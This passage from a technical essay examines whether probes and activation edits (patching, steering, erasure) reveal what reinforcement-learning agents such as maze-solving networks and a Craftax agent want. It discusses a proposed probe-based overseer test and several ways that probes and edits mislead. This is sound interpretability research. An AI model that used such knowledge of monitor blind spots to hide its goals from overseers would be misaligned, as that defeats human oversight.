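H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)],

where f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the true value y after seeing x. The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty compared with seeing nothing (∅):

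I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible function, and R² times the variance of Y when V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise. The R² of a probe for the cheese's column therefore measures the information usable by an observer limited to linear regression.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a network computes. Suppose a sign at a fork shows an arrow, and a lit lamp above it reverses its meaning. Let a be +1 if the arrow points right and −1 if it points left, and let b be +1 if the lamp is off and −1 if it is on. The right branch is correct when the product ab is +1. If all four combinations are equally likely, a and b together determine the correct branch, so they contain 1 bit about it. But the best linear probe on a and b, judged by cross-entropy, gives each branch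 a probability of 0.5, so a linear probe can use 0 bits. If a later layer has an activation equal to ab, a linear probe there can extract the whole bit, even though the layer contains no more information about the correct branch than a and b did.

This partly settles the dispute about size, because small and large probes measure different things, but it leaves open which set V to choose. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have the same form as the part of the network that reads the activations. If the policy turns a layer into action logits with a weighted sum, the matching probe is linear. If the next stage is a convolution followed by several more layers, a linear probe may underestimate what the network can extract from the activations.

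One probe was built like an attention head, the component a transformer uses to combine information from different words. English sentences contained about 31.2 bits of information about their grammatical structure, and the probe could extract 28.0 of them from BERT but far fewer from an untrained copy. However, none of BERT's own heads computed anything that strongly resembled the grammatical structure. A probe built like a component measures how much information that component could use, which is an upper limit on how much it does use.

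### Other inputs, networks and objects

An observation baseline measures how well the same kind of probe does when it is given the input instead of the activations. Researchers who probe language models often use the text as that input. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that uses only short strings of characters from the text, and *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses observable metadata as well as text.

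What a probe's win over a baseline shows depends heavily on the baseline's strength. In Sokoban, the activation probes easily beat a baseline that received only one square or a small patch of the board. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on test questions, calls for a comparison with random labels and with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. But for an agent, there is no natural limit on how strong to make the baseline. A predictor with the agent's full history of observations and unlimited computing power could run a copy of the agent and read the copy's activations, so it would always do at least as well as the probe. Beating a baseline can therefore show only that the activations make the target more accessible to an observer with limited information or computing power. A strong baseline is still useful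 when the labels come from behaviour, because it shows how predictable the agent's next move is from the situation.

An untrained network shows what the architecture does to the input before any learning. Random numbers, by contrast, would carry no information about the maze and would test only the probe's ability to memorise. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that randomising the representations and randomising the labels are equivalent controls.

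A probe can score about equally well on trained and untrained networks even when their representations differ. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version whose layers had random weights on top of trained word vectors. However, selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, which means that the random tags were harder to learn from the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the trained layer relied less on recognising words and more on something the network had learned. They also describe earlier work in which trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probe had fewer training examples. A maze researcher who finds similar scores could likewise retrain both probes on 50 mazes instead of 800.

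A network trained for another goal is a stricter comparison, since all maze training may teach a network to pick out objects from walls. A distractor object, such as the red gem in the cheese network, tests whether one network favours its target over other things in view. The cleaner gem experiment suggested earlier, with one agent trained to seek each object, combines the two controls. Here are invented scores for it:

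| | Probe for cheese | Probe for gem | Cheese minus gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-seeking mouse | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Gem-seeking mouse | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

If the cheese were merely easier to see, its lead would be about the same in both mice. The 0.25 difference between the leads is the part that depends on what the mouse learned to seek. Showing that this difference exceeds the usual variation between networks would require several training runs of each kind.

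Testing the probe on unseen levels prevents it from recognising mazes, but the levels should be new to the agent as well. A blind navigation agent trained in a single environment with fixed coordinates reached its target 100% of the time there and 0% elsewhere, because it had memorised the routes. An agent like that might also memorise the target's location in each level, and a probe could decode that location, but this wouldn't show how the agent finds targets in general.

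### A tie in Craftax

Colognese and Jozdien's probes and the Sokoban probes beat at least some of their baselines, but the goal probes described in the blog post *Searching for Goals* did not. The agent in that post played Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft that rewards increasingly difficult achievements. To earn them, the agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and craft tools. The researcher expected that such a varied game might lead an agent to develop a general ability to pursue goals, which people could then direct at a goal of their choice.

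The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters that read a buffer of past observations. It trained for 1 billion steps and received a symbolic description of its surroundings instead of an image. The researcher trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict which of several candidate goals it was pursuing, and baseline probes to predict the same goal from the raw observation.

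The activation probes were highly accurate, and so were the baselines. In Craftax, the agent's view and inventory often make it clear what to do next. Adding the probes' vectors to the agent's activations did not steer it toward other goals.

A second approach changed the weights. The researcher trained the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and heavily penalised the absolute size of the changes to its weights. The researcher then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent and measured how much of the new reward this hybrid earned over 1,000 episodes. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01–1%) was enough for the hybrid to do as well as the fully retrained agent. This method produced agents that hunted cows, made torches or built bridges across water.

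The researcher tentatively suggests that the agent seems to have separate sets of weights for particular goals, with no common slot into which one could write any goal. The grafts may simply strengthen reflexes, such as mining coal whenever it is nearby, without involving long-term planning.

Even this may overstate what was present in the original agent. A penalty on absolute changes favours solutions in which few weights change, so the method probably accounts for some of the sparsity. The copied weights also come from training on the new reward, so the graft shows that a small change is enough to redirect the agent, but not that the original agent already stored its goals in those places. Repeating the graft with an agent that had never been rewarded for killing cows would help distinguish the two possibilities.

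### Does a tie show that there is no goal?

*Searching for Goals* makes two unreliable inferences. It infers from the tie between the probes that the activations contain "no additional information about goals relative to the agent's observation", and from this that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals.

Two probes can get the same score by being right on different steps. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 steps on which the agent will go for either wood or coal. On 800 of them the choice is obvious from the observation, and on the other 200 it depends on what happened earlier. The observation probe gets the 800 right and half of the 200, for a score of 900. The activation probe might also score 900 by getting all 200 of the unclear steps right but only 700 of the obvious ones, because the network has discarded some details of the observation.

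Let o be +1 when the observation points to wood, −1 when it points to coal, and 0 when it is unclear. Let a be the activation probe's answer, coded +1 for wood and −1 for coal. The sign of 2o + a is correct on all 1,000 steps, so the activations contained information that the observation lacked. Subtracting one score from the other hid this.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, designed a method for this situation. They train one probe on the baseline B together with the activations h, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations, and take the difference:

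Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

In the Craftax example, the conditional method gives 100% − 90% = 10 points, while plain subtraction gives 0. The two methods also differ on real networks. For parts of speech in ELMo, plain subtraction of a word-vector baseline gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while the conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent decline between layers therefore came from losing information that the word vectors already had.

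Even if the conditional method also found nothing, the agent could still represent its goal. The result would show only that the activations add nothing a linear probe could use beyond the observation. For example, a mouse that heads for visible cheese must get the cheese's position from the image. If a linear probe on the pixels always finds the cheese, no probe on the activations can do better, even if the policy relies completely on those activations. A tie is therefore weaker evidence against a goal representation when the baseline is more accurate.

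When a probe finds nothing, it may also have missed information that was there. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for traces of the rejected route when a language model chose between two routes through a small network of states. The probe identified a state on the rejected route in both versions of a problem for 2.0% of pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice. Later checks showed that the probe could not reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt, so its failure is little evidence that the model ignored the other route. A probe for Craftax goals should first pass a similar check, such as recovering an object that the agent saw a few steps earlier and that is now out of view.

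Sion's later experiment suggests a better test. It used pairs of problems in which the correct answer changed but everything available to the baseline stayed the same. A decoder given only the unchanging parts must give the same answer twice, so it can be right at most half the time. Sion's new probe scored 52.1%, which is not clearly above that limit. In Craftax, one could collect pairs of moments at which the agent sees the same thing and carries the same items but goes on to do different things because of its past. The observation baseline could then score at most 50%, while a probe that read a stored goal could score higher.

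The tie therefore shows only that these probes could not distinguish a stored goal from an accurate reading of the situation. The failed steering is stronger evidence, because steering would probably have worked if the agent relied on the directions the probes found. The agent may still store its goals in other directions or in a non-linear form.

Even if the probe had beaten every baseline, that would not have shown whether the policy uses the information the probe decodes. None of these comparisons runs the part of the network that turns activations into actions, so the results for the two-activation mouse would be the same whether its policy followed the cheese or the corner. The controls can show that a layer encodes the target and how accessible it is. To find out whether the policy uses it, a researcher has to change the activations and observe what the mouse does.

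## How can one test whether the policy uses the decoded goal?

Suppose the mouse is at a fork with the cheese to its left, and a probe reads "left" from the network's activations. There are three common ways to change this information in the network without changing the image.

Patching inserts activations from another run, such as one in which the cheese was on the right. If the policy uses them to locate the cheese, the mouse should now turn right. A researcher can patch a whole layer, a few channels or a single direction v of length 1:

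h′ = h + (v · h_other − v · h) v.

This gives h the other run's value along v and changes nothing perpendicular to v.

Steering adds a vector, often the probe's own weights w, scaled by a chosen number α:

h′ = h + αw.

The mouse should then go wherever the probe now places the cheese.

Erasure removes whatever the probe reads:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w.

After erasure, w · h′ is zero in every maze, so the probe always gives the same answer. If the mouse needs the erased information, it should get worse at finding cheese but still walk down corridors normally. This is the least specific of the three tests because we can predict only that the mouse will do worse, not where it will go instead.

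The two-activation mouse shows what each test should find. Its activations are the cheese's side g and the corner's side s. Let the cheese be on the left and the corner on the right, and edit only g:

| Edit | Corner-seeking mouse: probability of "right" | Cheese-seeking mouse: probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Patch g from a maze with cheese on the right | 0.98 | 0.98 |
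| Steer by adding 2 to g | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Erase g | 0.98 | 0.50 |

A probe for g is equally accurate on both mice, but all three edits tell them apart.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The best-known test of this kind on a maze agent started from visual inspection of activations rather than a probe. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* studied the 5×5 network, which sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. When the cheese was moved, the activations in 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network visibly followed it. Channel 55, for example, is positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere.

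They tested these 11 channels by resampling. They ran the network on a second maze, stored the channels' activations, and inserted them while the network processed the first maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the inserted activations should not change the mouse's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ. When the cheese is in a different place in the second maze, the mouse should act as if the cheese in the first maze had moved there.

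The researchers did this in 200 mazes and checked the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The mouse's most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched.

The 11% means the channels also carry other information that affects the policy, perhaps about nearby walls. Some of these changes may have come from squares where two actions were almost equally likely, so a tiny disturbance was enough to reverse their order.

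The 40% is harder to judge because we don't know how high it could have been. If both cheese positions lie up the same branch, even a perfect edit wouldn't change the action, and this mouse often heads for the corner wherever the cheese is. The figure also counts any change of action, including changes that don't lead towards the new position. A stricter test would count how often the edited network picks the same action as the unedited network does when the real cheese is moved to that position.

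The researchers also measured the average change in action probabilities over all open squares of 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 randomly chosen ones.

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese position could differ. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the blog post that preceded the paper, Turner calls these results a bit weaker than expected under the hypothesis. Averaging may obscure large changes at a few important squares, since a mouse in the middle of a corridor has few choices to make.

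### Sending the mouse somewhere else

The researchers then edited the channels by hand. They set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, the one in channel 55 at the position corresponding to a chosen square. The mouse often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. The edit didn't work for every square, and it worked less well the farther the square was from the path to the top-right corner.

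To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and tried to send the mouse to every open square in turn. For a target t steps away they calculated

P = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t),

the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along the shortest path. In 13×13 mazes, this path probability averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0. These are probabilities per step, so the small difference adds up. Over ten steps, 0.647 per step gives a 1.3% chance of walking straight to the target without a detour, and 0.695 gives 2.6%.

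Both edits had less effect than putting real cheese on the target square. The researchers infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels, which is plausible because they picked the channels by eye and from a single layer. But the edits may also have been weaker because raising one activation per channel only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces. To separate the two explanations, one could record the full activations of the 11 channels with cheese on the target square and patch them into a run of the same maze without cheese. Any remaining difference in effect would have to come from outside those channels.

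Another edit used a "cheese vector", the layer's activations with cheese in the maze minus its activations without cheese. The researchers computed the vector once per maze, with the mouse at the start, and subtracted it at every later position. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. In some mazes, but not all, the mouse behaved exactly as if there were no cheese. A vector computed in one maze also worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position.

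Adding the cheese vector had no effect. The blog post suggests that the network already detects the cheese perfectly well, so a stronger signal makes no difference. A researcher who had only tried adding the vector might have concluded that the policy didn't use it. A "top-right vector" also worked in only one direction. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

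### Erasing everything a probe can read

A single projection usually isn't enough to erase a property, because a new probe can find it again in another direction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeated the step. They trained a probe with weight table W, projected the activations onto the space that W ignores,

h′ = (I − W⁺W) h,

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, and trained a new probe on the result. They continued until no linear probe did clearly better than guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then measured how much worse the network did its original task.

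The network was BERT, which predicts words in a text, and the properties were grammatical. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. Before any edit, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
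| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Information about where a phrase starts was easy to decode, but erasing it did not hurt BERT's performance. Erasing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. The last row shows why this control matters. BERT has only 768 activations per word at this layer, so removing any 738 directions destroys almost all of its performance.

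In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so it may have needed little grammatical information. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for erasing random directions. Whether a network uses a property can therefore depend on the situation. For example, a mouse in a maze may rely on the cheese's position when it reaches a fork but not need it while moving along a corridor.

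INLP removes many directions, and some of them may matter for other reasons. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, looked for the smallest edit that would do the job. They proved that a linear probe trained with a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activations are the same for every class. For a single label, their edit is

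h′ = h − [β · (h − μ) / (β · σ)] σ, with β = Σ⁻¹σ.

Here μ is the mean activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, σ is the vector of their covariances with the label, and β is the weight vector of the least-squares probe. The edit therefore measures the label along β but subtracts it along σ, the direction in which the average activations of the two classes differ. The method also works for numerical labels if the probe is a least-squares regression. Erasing the cheese's column and row would remove at most two directions.

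LEACE removed 17 directions to erase part-of-speech information from a layer of BERT, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds without fully erasing it. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the two methods give different answers about where BERT relies on parts of speech. LEACE is the better guide because its smaller edit removes less of the other information in the layer.

Even the smallest complete erasure can damage a policy that never used the property. Suppose again that the cheese and the corner are on the same side in 90% of mazes, and erase the cheese's side g from the corner-seeking mouse:

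| Edit | Activations afterwards | Probability of the corner's side when the cheese is there too | When the cheese is on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (g, s) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| One projection | (0, s) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| INLP | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LEACE | (0, s − 0.8g) | 0.69 | 0.999 |

After one projection, a new probe can still predict the cheese's side from the corner's side. INLP then removes the corner's side too, and the mouse has to guess which way to turn. LEACE subtracts only the part of s that g predicts, but the mouse still becomes less sure which way to turn in most mazes. Fitting the eraser on mazes in which the sides of the cheese and the corner are unrelated fixes this, because LEACE then leaves s unchanged.

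A policy might also keep using information that remains after linear erasure. In the last row, s − 0.8g is ±0.2 when the two sides agree and ±1.8 when they differ, so a non-linear layer could recover g perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the averages are equal. In this example, s − 0.8g ranks a maze with cheese on the right above one with cheese on the left 81% of the time.

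### How an edit can succeed for the wrong reason

Almost any large disturbance to the activations will change what an agent does. When the researchers added random numbers of about the same size as those in the cheese vector, the mouse's behaviour became somewhat incoherent. In Sokoban, even random vectors sometimes made the agent take the longer route. The evidence that the policy uses the decoded goal is therefore how much more often the agent behaves as expected for the edited goal with the real vector than with several random ones.

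Two vectors of equal length can still disturb a network by different amounts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared vectors in language models at strengths that changed predictions on unrelated text equally. For the mouse, one could scale the vectors so that they change its action probabilities equally in mazes without cheese.

Edits can also push activations outside the range the network normally produces, where its later layers may behave differently. The researchers chose +5.5 for channel 55 because it worked well in one maze, but real cheese may never produce that value. Copying real activations reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose two activations, plotted as a point, always lie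 within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first activation from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Similarly, resampling 11 channels can leave them encoding one cheese position while the remaining 117 encode another.

To show how this could mislead, Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the difference between the average activations of A and B made the network classify both examples of B as A. But in one example, the entire score came from a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural input, so the edit produced the right answer through a mechanism the network never normally uses. They advise researchers to report how far their edits move activations from the natural range, and to try the same edit in different contexts.

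*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, automates part of this check. It measures the distance of an edited activation from the normal ones,

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the normal activations, and by default flags any edit with D above 2. By this formula, though, an ordinary vector of 256 activations has a distance of about √256 = 16. It is safer to compare the edited activations with the distances of untouched ones from other mazes.

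### The dormant route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a subtler way for patching to mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The unit h₃ carries x to the output. h₁ also holds x but does not affect the output. h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant.

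Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Along this direction, the two runs differ only because h₁ differs, but the patch spreads the change equally over h₁ and h₂. The activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A successful patch should give this output, but this one left h₃ unchanged, the only unit that normally carries x to the output.

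For a goal probe, h₁ could be a leftover copy of the cheese's position and h₂ an unused connection to the action "left". Patching along their sum might redirect the mouse even if its policy ignores the cheese.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. To find a direction that encodes which name came first, they used an optimisation method that searches for directions whose patching changes the output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

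| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| A whole layer of hidden units | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All activations passed to the next layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in those activations | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

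One direction inside the hidden layer had a large effect, which is suspicious because patching the whole layer did nothing useful. Most of that effect also depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. The direction in the activations passed to the next layer held up under the same check.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as a real part of how networks represent information. They apply the check to h₃'s direction in the three-unit network, which everyone agrees is genuine. Removing the part of this direction that the output weights ignore lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so it fails the check too.

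That result holds only if the shortened direction is not rescaled. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and at that length the shortened direction gives 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because a network with a single output has only one direction that its output weights respond to. The check therefore can't tell the two directions apart in the toy network, although it did distinguish them in GPT-2.

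Wu and colleagues also count flipping 4.2% of answers as finding nothing, since their own work often reaches much higher figures, such as about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this job, so one that removes half of the preference still matters. Whatever we call the effect, no input to the toy network produces the state (3, 2, 1), so a patch that works by creating such a state doesn't show how the network normally carries x.

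### How an edit can fail although the policy uses the goal

A policy may store several copies of the same information. Suppose the mouse stores three copies of g and its policy adds them up. Reversing one copy doesn't change the direction of the total, so the mouse takes the same branch. It switches only if we reverse two or more copies. Zeroing channel 55 only slightly reduced the maze agent's tendency to go to the cheese, which makes sense if ten other channels also track the cheese. Makelov and colleagues note that some networks also have backup components that become active when another stops working.

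A test can also fail because the best direction for reading a variable may not be the best for changing it. Suppose one activation holds g plus some noise n, and another holds only n. The probe (1, −1) subtracts the noise and recovers g exactly. But when the cheese changes sides, only the first activation changes on average, so the activations naturally shift along (1, 0). If the policy reads only the first activation, a step of length 1 along the probe's direction changes that activation by only 0.71, rather than 1. The LEACE formula likewise uses β for reading and σ for changing.

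Sadeghi and Becker measured the difference in three language models, using directions of the form

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two classes and Σ_W is the covariance within the classes. A small λ gives a direction suited to probing, and a very large λ gives the mean difference itself. For whether an answer was true and whether a review was positive, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. But the best probe for truth had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

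For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best probing directions were. These probes were computed from a formula rather than trained in the usual way, and none of the models was acting in an environment, but it takes little extra work to try steering with the mean difference as well as the probe's weights. This might be worth trying with the Craftax probes, since adding their vectors did not steer the agent.

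*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) finds a stronger separation between detection and steering for mathematical concepts. Vectors that can detect a concept in a text do not make the model write about it, and vectors that make the model write the concept's name detect the concept only weakly.

### What the four possible results show

One can test whether a probe decodes the goal and whether editing the activations redirects the agent as expected for that goal. An edit counts as effective here only if it clearly outperforms random edits of equal size.

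| | The edit is effective | The edit is not effective |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is decodable | Evidence that the policy uses this information, if the edit stays within the normal range and doesn't work through a dormant route | The information is present, but there is no evidence that the policy uses it. It may use another copy, direction or layer |
| The goal is not decodable | The edited activations can influence behaviour. They may hold the goal in a form the probe can't read, or the edit may have created a new route | No evidence of a goal representation here. It may still exist elsewhere or in a non-linear form |

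The cheese-tracking channels belong in the top-left cell because the cheese's position is visible in them and the effect of resampling them depends on that position. Resampling random channels shows no such dependence. These results establish only partial use, since the edits had a weaker effect than real cheese and the channels also carried other information. BERT's phrase boundaries belong in the top-right cell when the word is visible.

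The bottom-left cell is the easiest to misread, because a strong enough edit can force almost any action. Adding a large number to the logit for "left" will turn the mouse left at every fork, whether or not it has a goal. An edit that represents a goal should make the mouse head towards the same place from different starting squares, taking different actions to get there.

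## Does a decoded target show what the agent wants?

Editing the cheese-tracking channels changes where the mouse goes, so its policy uses them at least in part. To fetch the cheese, the mouse needs information about the cheese's location (loosely, a belief) and something that makes it go there (a goal). Changing either could send the mouse somewhere else, so the edits don't show what the channels contribute.

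Chalmers gives an example in which a successful edit clearly concerns a belief rather than a goal. Researchers used a probe on a network that plays the board game Othello, and changed the activations for one square from "black tile" to "white tile". The network then made moves that suited a white tile.

The difference matters to overseers because, as Chalmers points out, believing an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal. Chalmers thinks probing suits beliefs but does not obviously extend to goals, since a researcher with no independent information about an agent's goals has no labels to train on. For beliefs, the labels come from the world. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, trains probes to predict an agent's position, whether it has a key and the status of a door. It combines their outputs into a probability for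 each possible state of the task and calls the result the agent's belief. A probe for the cheese's position is also trained on labels from the world.

### The objection to channel 55

In the comments on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". When the cheese moves, the agent's model of where the cheese is should change first, and channel 55 changes in this way. On this reading, editing the channel gives the mouse a false belief about where the cheese is, and the mouse heads there because its tendency to go to cheese is unchanged.

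Peli Grietzer, who had found channel 55, replied that the cheese-tracking channels differ in their effects. Edits to channels 55 and 88 redirect the mouse similarly, but edits to channel 42 work only in certain parts of the maze. Grietzer saw each channel as a "perceptual gate" to a separate computation that encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. These differences are evidence that the later layers contain several cheese-seeking mechanisms, but the channels that feed those mechanisms could still carry only the cheese's location.

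Another reply from the team questioned the distinction. It defined cheese-seeking motivation as whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese. It argued that any motivation must consist of simple operations that are not motivational, so each part will look like a record of fact when examined alone. That seems right, so we shouldn't expect any single activation to look like wanting, and channel 55 is at most one part of the motivation. The weights that turn its signal into movement are another part, and a probe on the channel doesn't read them.

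The reader accepted that motivation reduces to simple operations but doubted that editing beliefs would give people reliable control over a more capable agent. It is hard to predict what an agent that makes complicated plans will do with a false belief, and harder to find the false belief that would make it put the red balls in the blue basket. The team agreed and said it was more interested in how training builds motivation.

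The cheese vector also seems to affect what the mouse perceives. Grietzer suggested that subtracting it blinds the mouse to cheese at one location, which would explain why the vector works in other mazes only if their cheese is in nearly the same place. Another commenter proposed repeating the subtraction at every layer. At the input, subtraction removes the cheese from the image. The layer where it stops having this effect might be where the mouse begins to plan its moves. The experiment would take little effort, but the subtraction could also fail at a later layer because the vector was computed with the mouse at the start and no longer fits once the mouse has moved.

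### Seeking and avoiding

An agent that avoids an object needs to know where the object is as much as one that seeks it. Let g be the cheese's side, as in the two-activation mouse. One mouse has logits of −2g for "left" and 2g for "right", and another has the same logits with the signs reversed.

| Cheese | g | Seeking mouse: probability of "right" | Avoiding mouse: probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
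| right | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| left | −1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| either side, g erased | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A probe decodes g perfectly from both mice, and erasing g has the same effect on both. Patching or steering g distinguishes them, because the seeking mouse moves towards the edited location and the avoiding mouse moves away from it. To show what the agent wants, an experiment therefore has to report which way an edit changed the agent's action, not just that it changed.

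Colognese and Jozdien proposed a test in which an overseer stops the agent if a probe finds the gem more easily than the cheese. But a mouse that had learned to avoid gems might fail that test because it was tracking them so carefully. Colognese and Jozdien acknowledge that their method can't distinguish going to the cheese from avoiding it.

The cheese's location doesn't show how strongly it attracts the mouse. On its way to the top-right corner, the 5×5 mouse makes a four-square detour for the cheese in one maze but won't make a two-square detour in another. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* attributes the difference to the cheese's distance from the corner, since cheese nearer the corner tends to attract this mouse more. In mazes without walls, probes on most layers of the same network detected perfectly whether there was cheese, wherever the mouse stood. But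 the cheese noticeably changed the mouse's moves only when the mouse was near it.

### Goals that never change

Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat plausibly has a representation of the current temperature and a goal, the temperature it aims for. We can build one from two units that take the room temperature T as input:

h₁ = max(0, 20 − T) and h₂ = max(0, T − 20).

The thermostat heats the room when h₁ is larger and cools it when h₂ is larger. The activations (h₁, h₂) are (3, 0) at 17 degrees and (0, 3) at 23 degrees. The target of 20 degrees appears only in the biases, the constants each unit adds to its weighted input. Every label for the target would be 20, so a probe would have no variation to learn from.

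The target does appear in a probe for room temperature. The formula T = 20 − h₁ + h₂ recovers the temperature exactly, and its constant, 20, is the target. But we can recognise 20 as the target only because we already know that the two units control the heating and cooling.

Reading the target from the weights is not straightforward either. If we triple the first unit's input weight and bias, from −1 and 20 to −3 and 60, and divide its output weight by three, the thermostat behaves exactly as before. The ratio of bias to weight still gives the target, but neither number does alone. This may be one reason the classifier that Rajcic and Søgaard trained on raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned.

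Adding a dial would make the target vary, but a probe on these two units might still fail to decode it. If the dial's setting D replaces 20, a room at 19 degrees with the dial at 22 produces the activations (3, 0), and so does a room at 15 degrees with the dial at 18. The units encode only the difference between D and T, which is enough for the thermostat to act. A goal can therefore control an agent's behaviour without being decodable from the layer that selects its actions.

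Constant goals have also made a probe's accuracy misleading in practice. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks. They trained a linear classifier on each agent's activations to predict which landmark each of the three would occupy at the end of the episode. The classifier was almost perfect for the third agent. But in episodes where the agents covered all the landmarks, that agent went to landmark 3 in 99% of cases, so the classifier could be right almost every time by always predicting landmark 3.

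Changing the third agent's partners revealed its preference much better than the probe did. The researchers paired it with two agents that always went to fixed landmarks, which left one landmark free. The group covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was free, but in only 5% and 2% when one of the others was.

Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents in each training episode to make the labels vary. The classifier was then right 50–70% of the time from the first hidden layer, compared with 33% for guessing, and it predicted the *other* agents' destinations more accurately from that layer than from the raw observation. The label in that case is a partner's goal, which the agent being probed may represent as a belief about the partner. Even that is uncertain, because if the agents always end on different landmarks, knowing an agent's own destination raises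 the chance of guessing a partner's from 33% to 50%.

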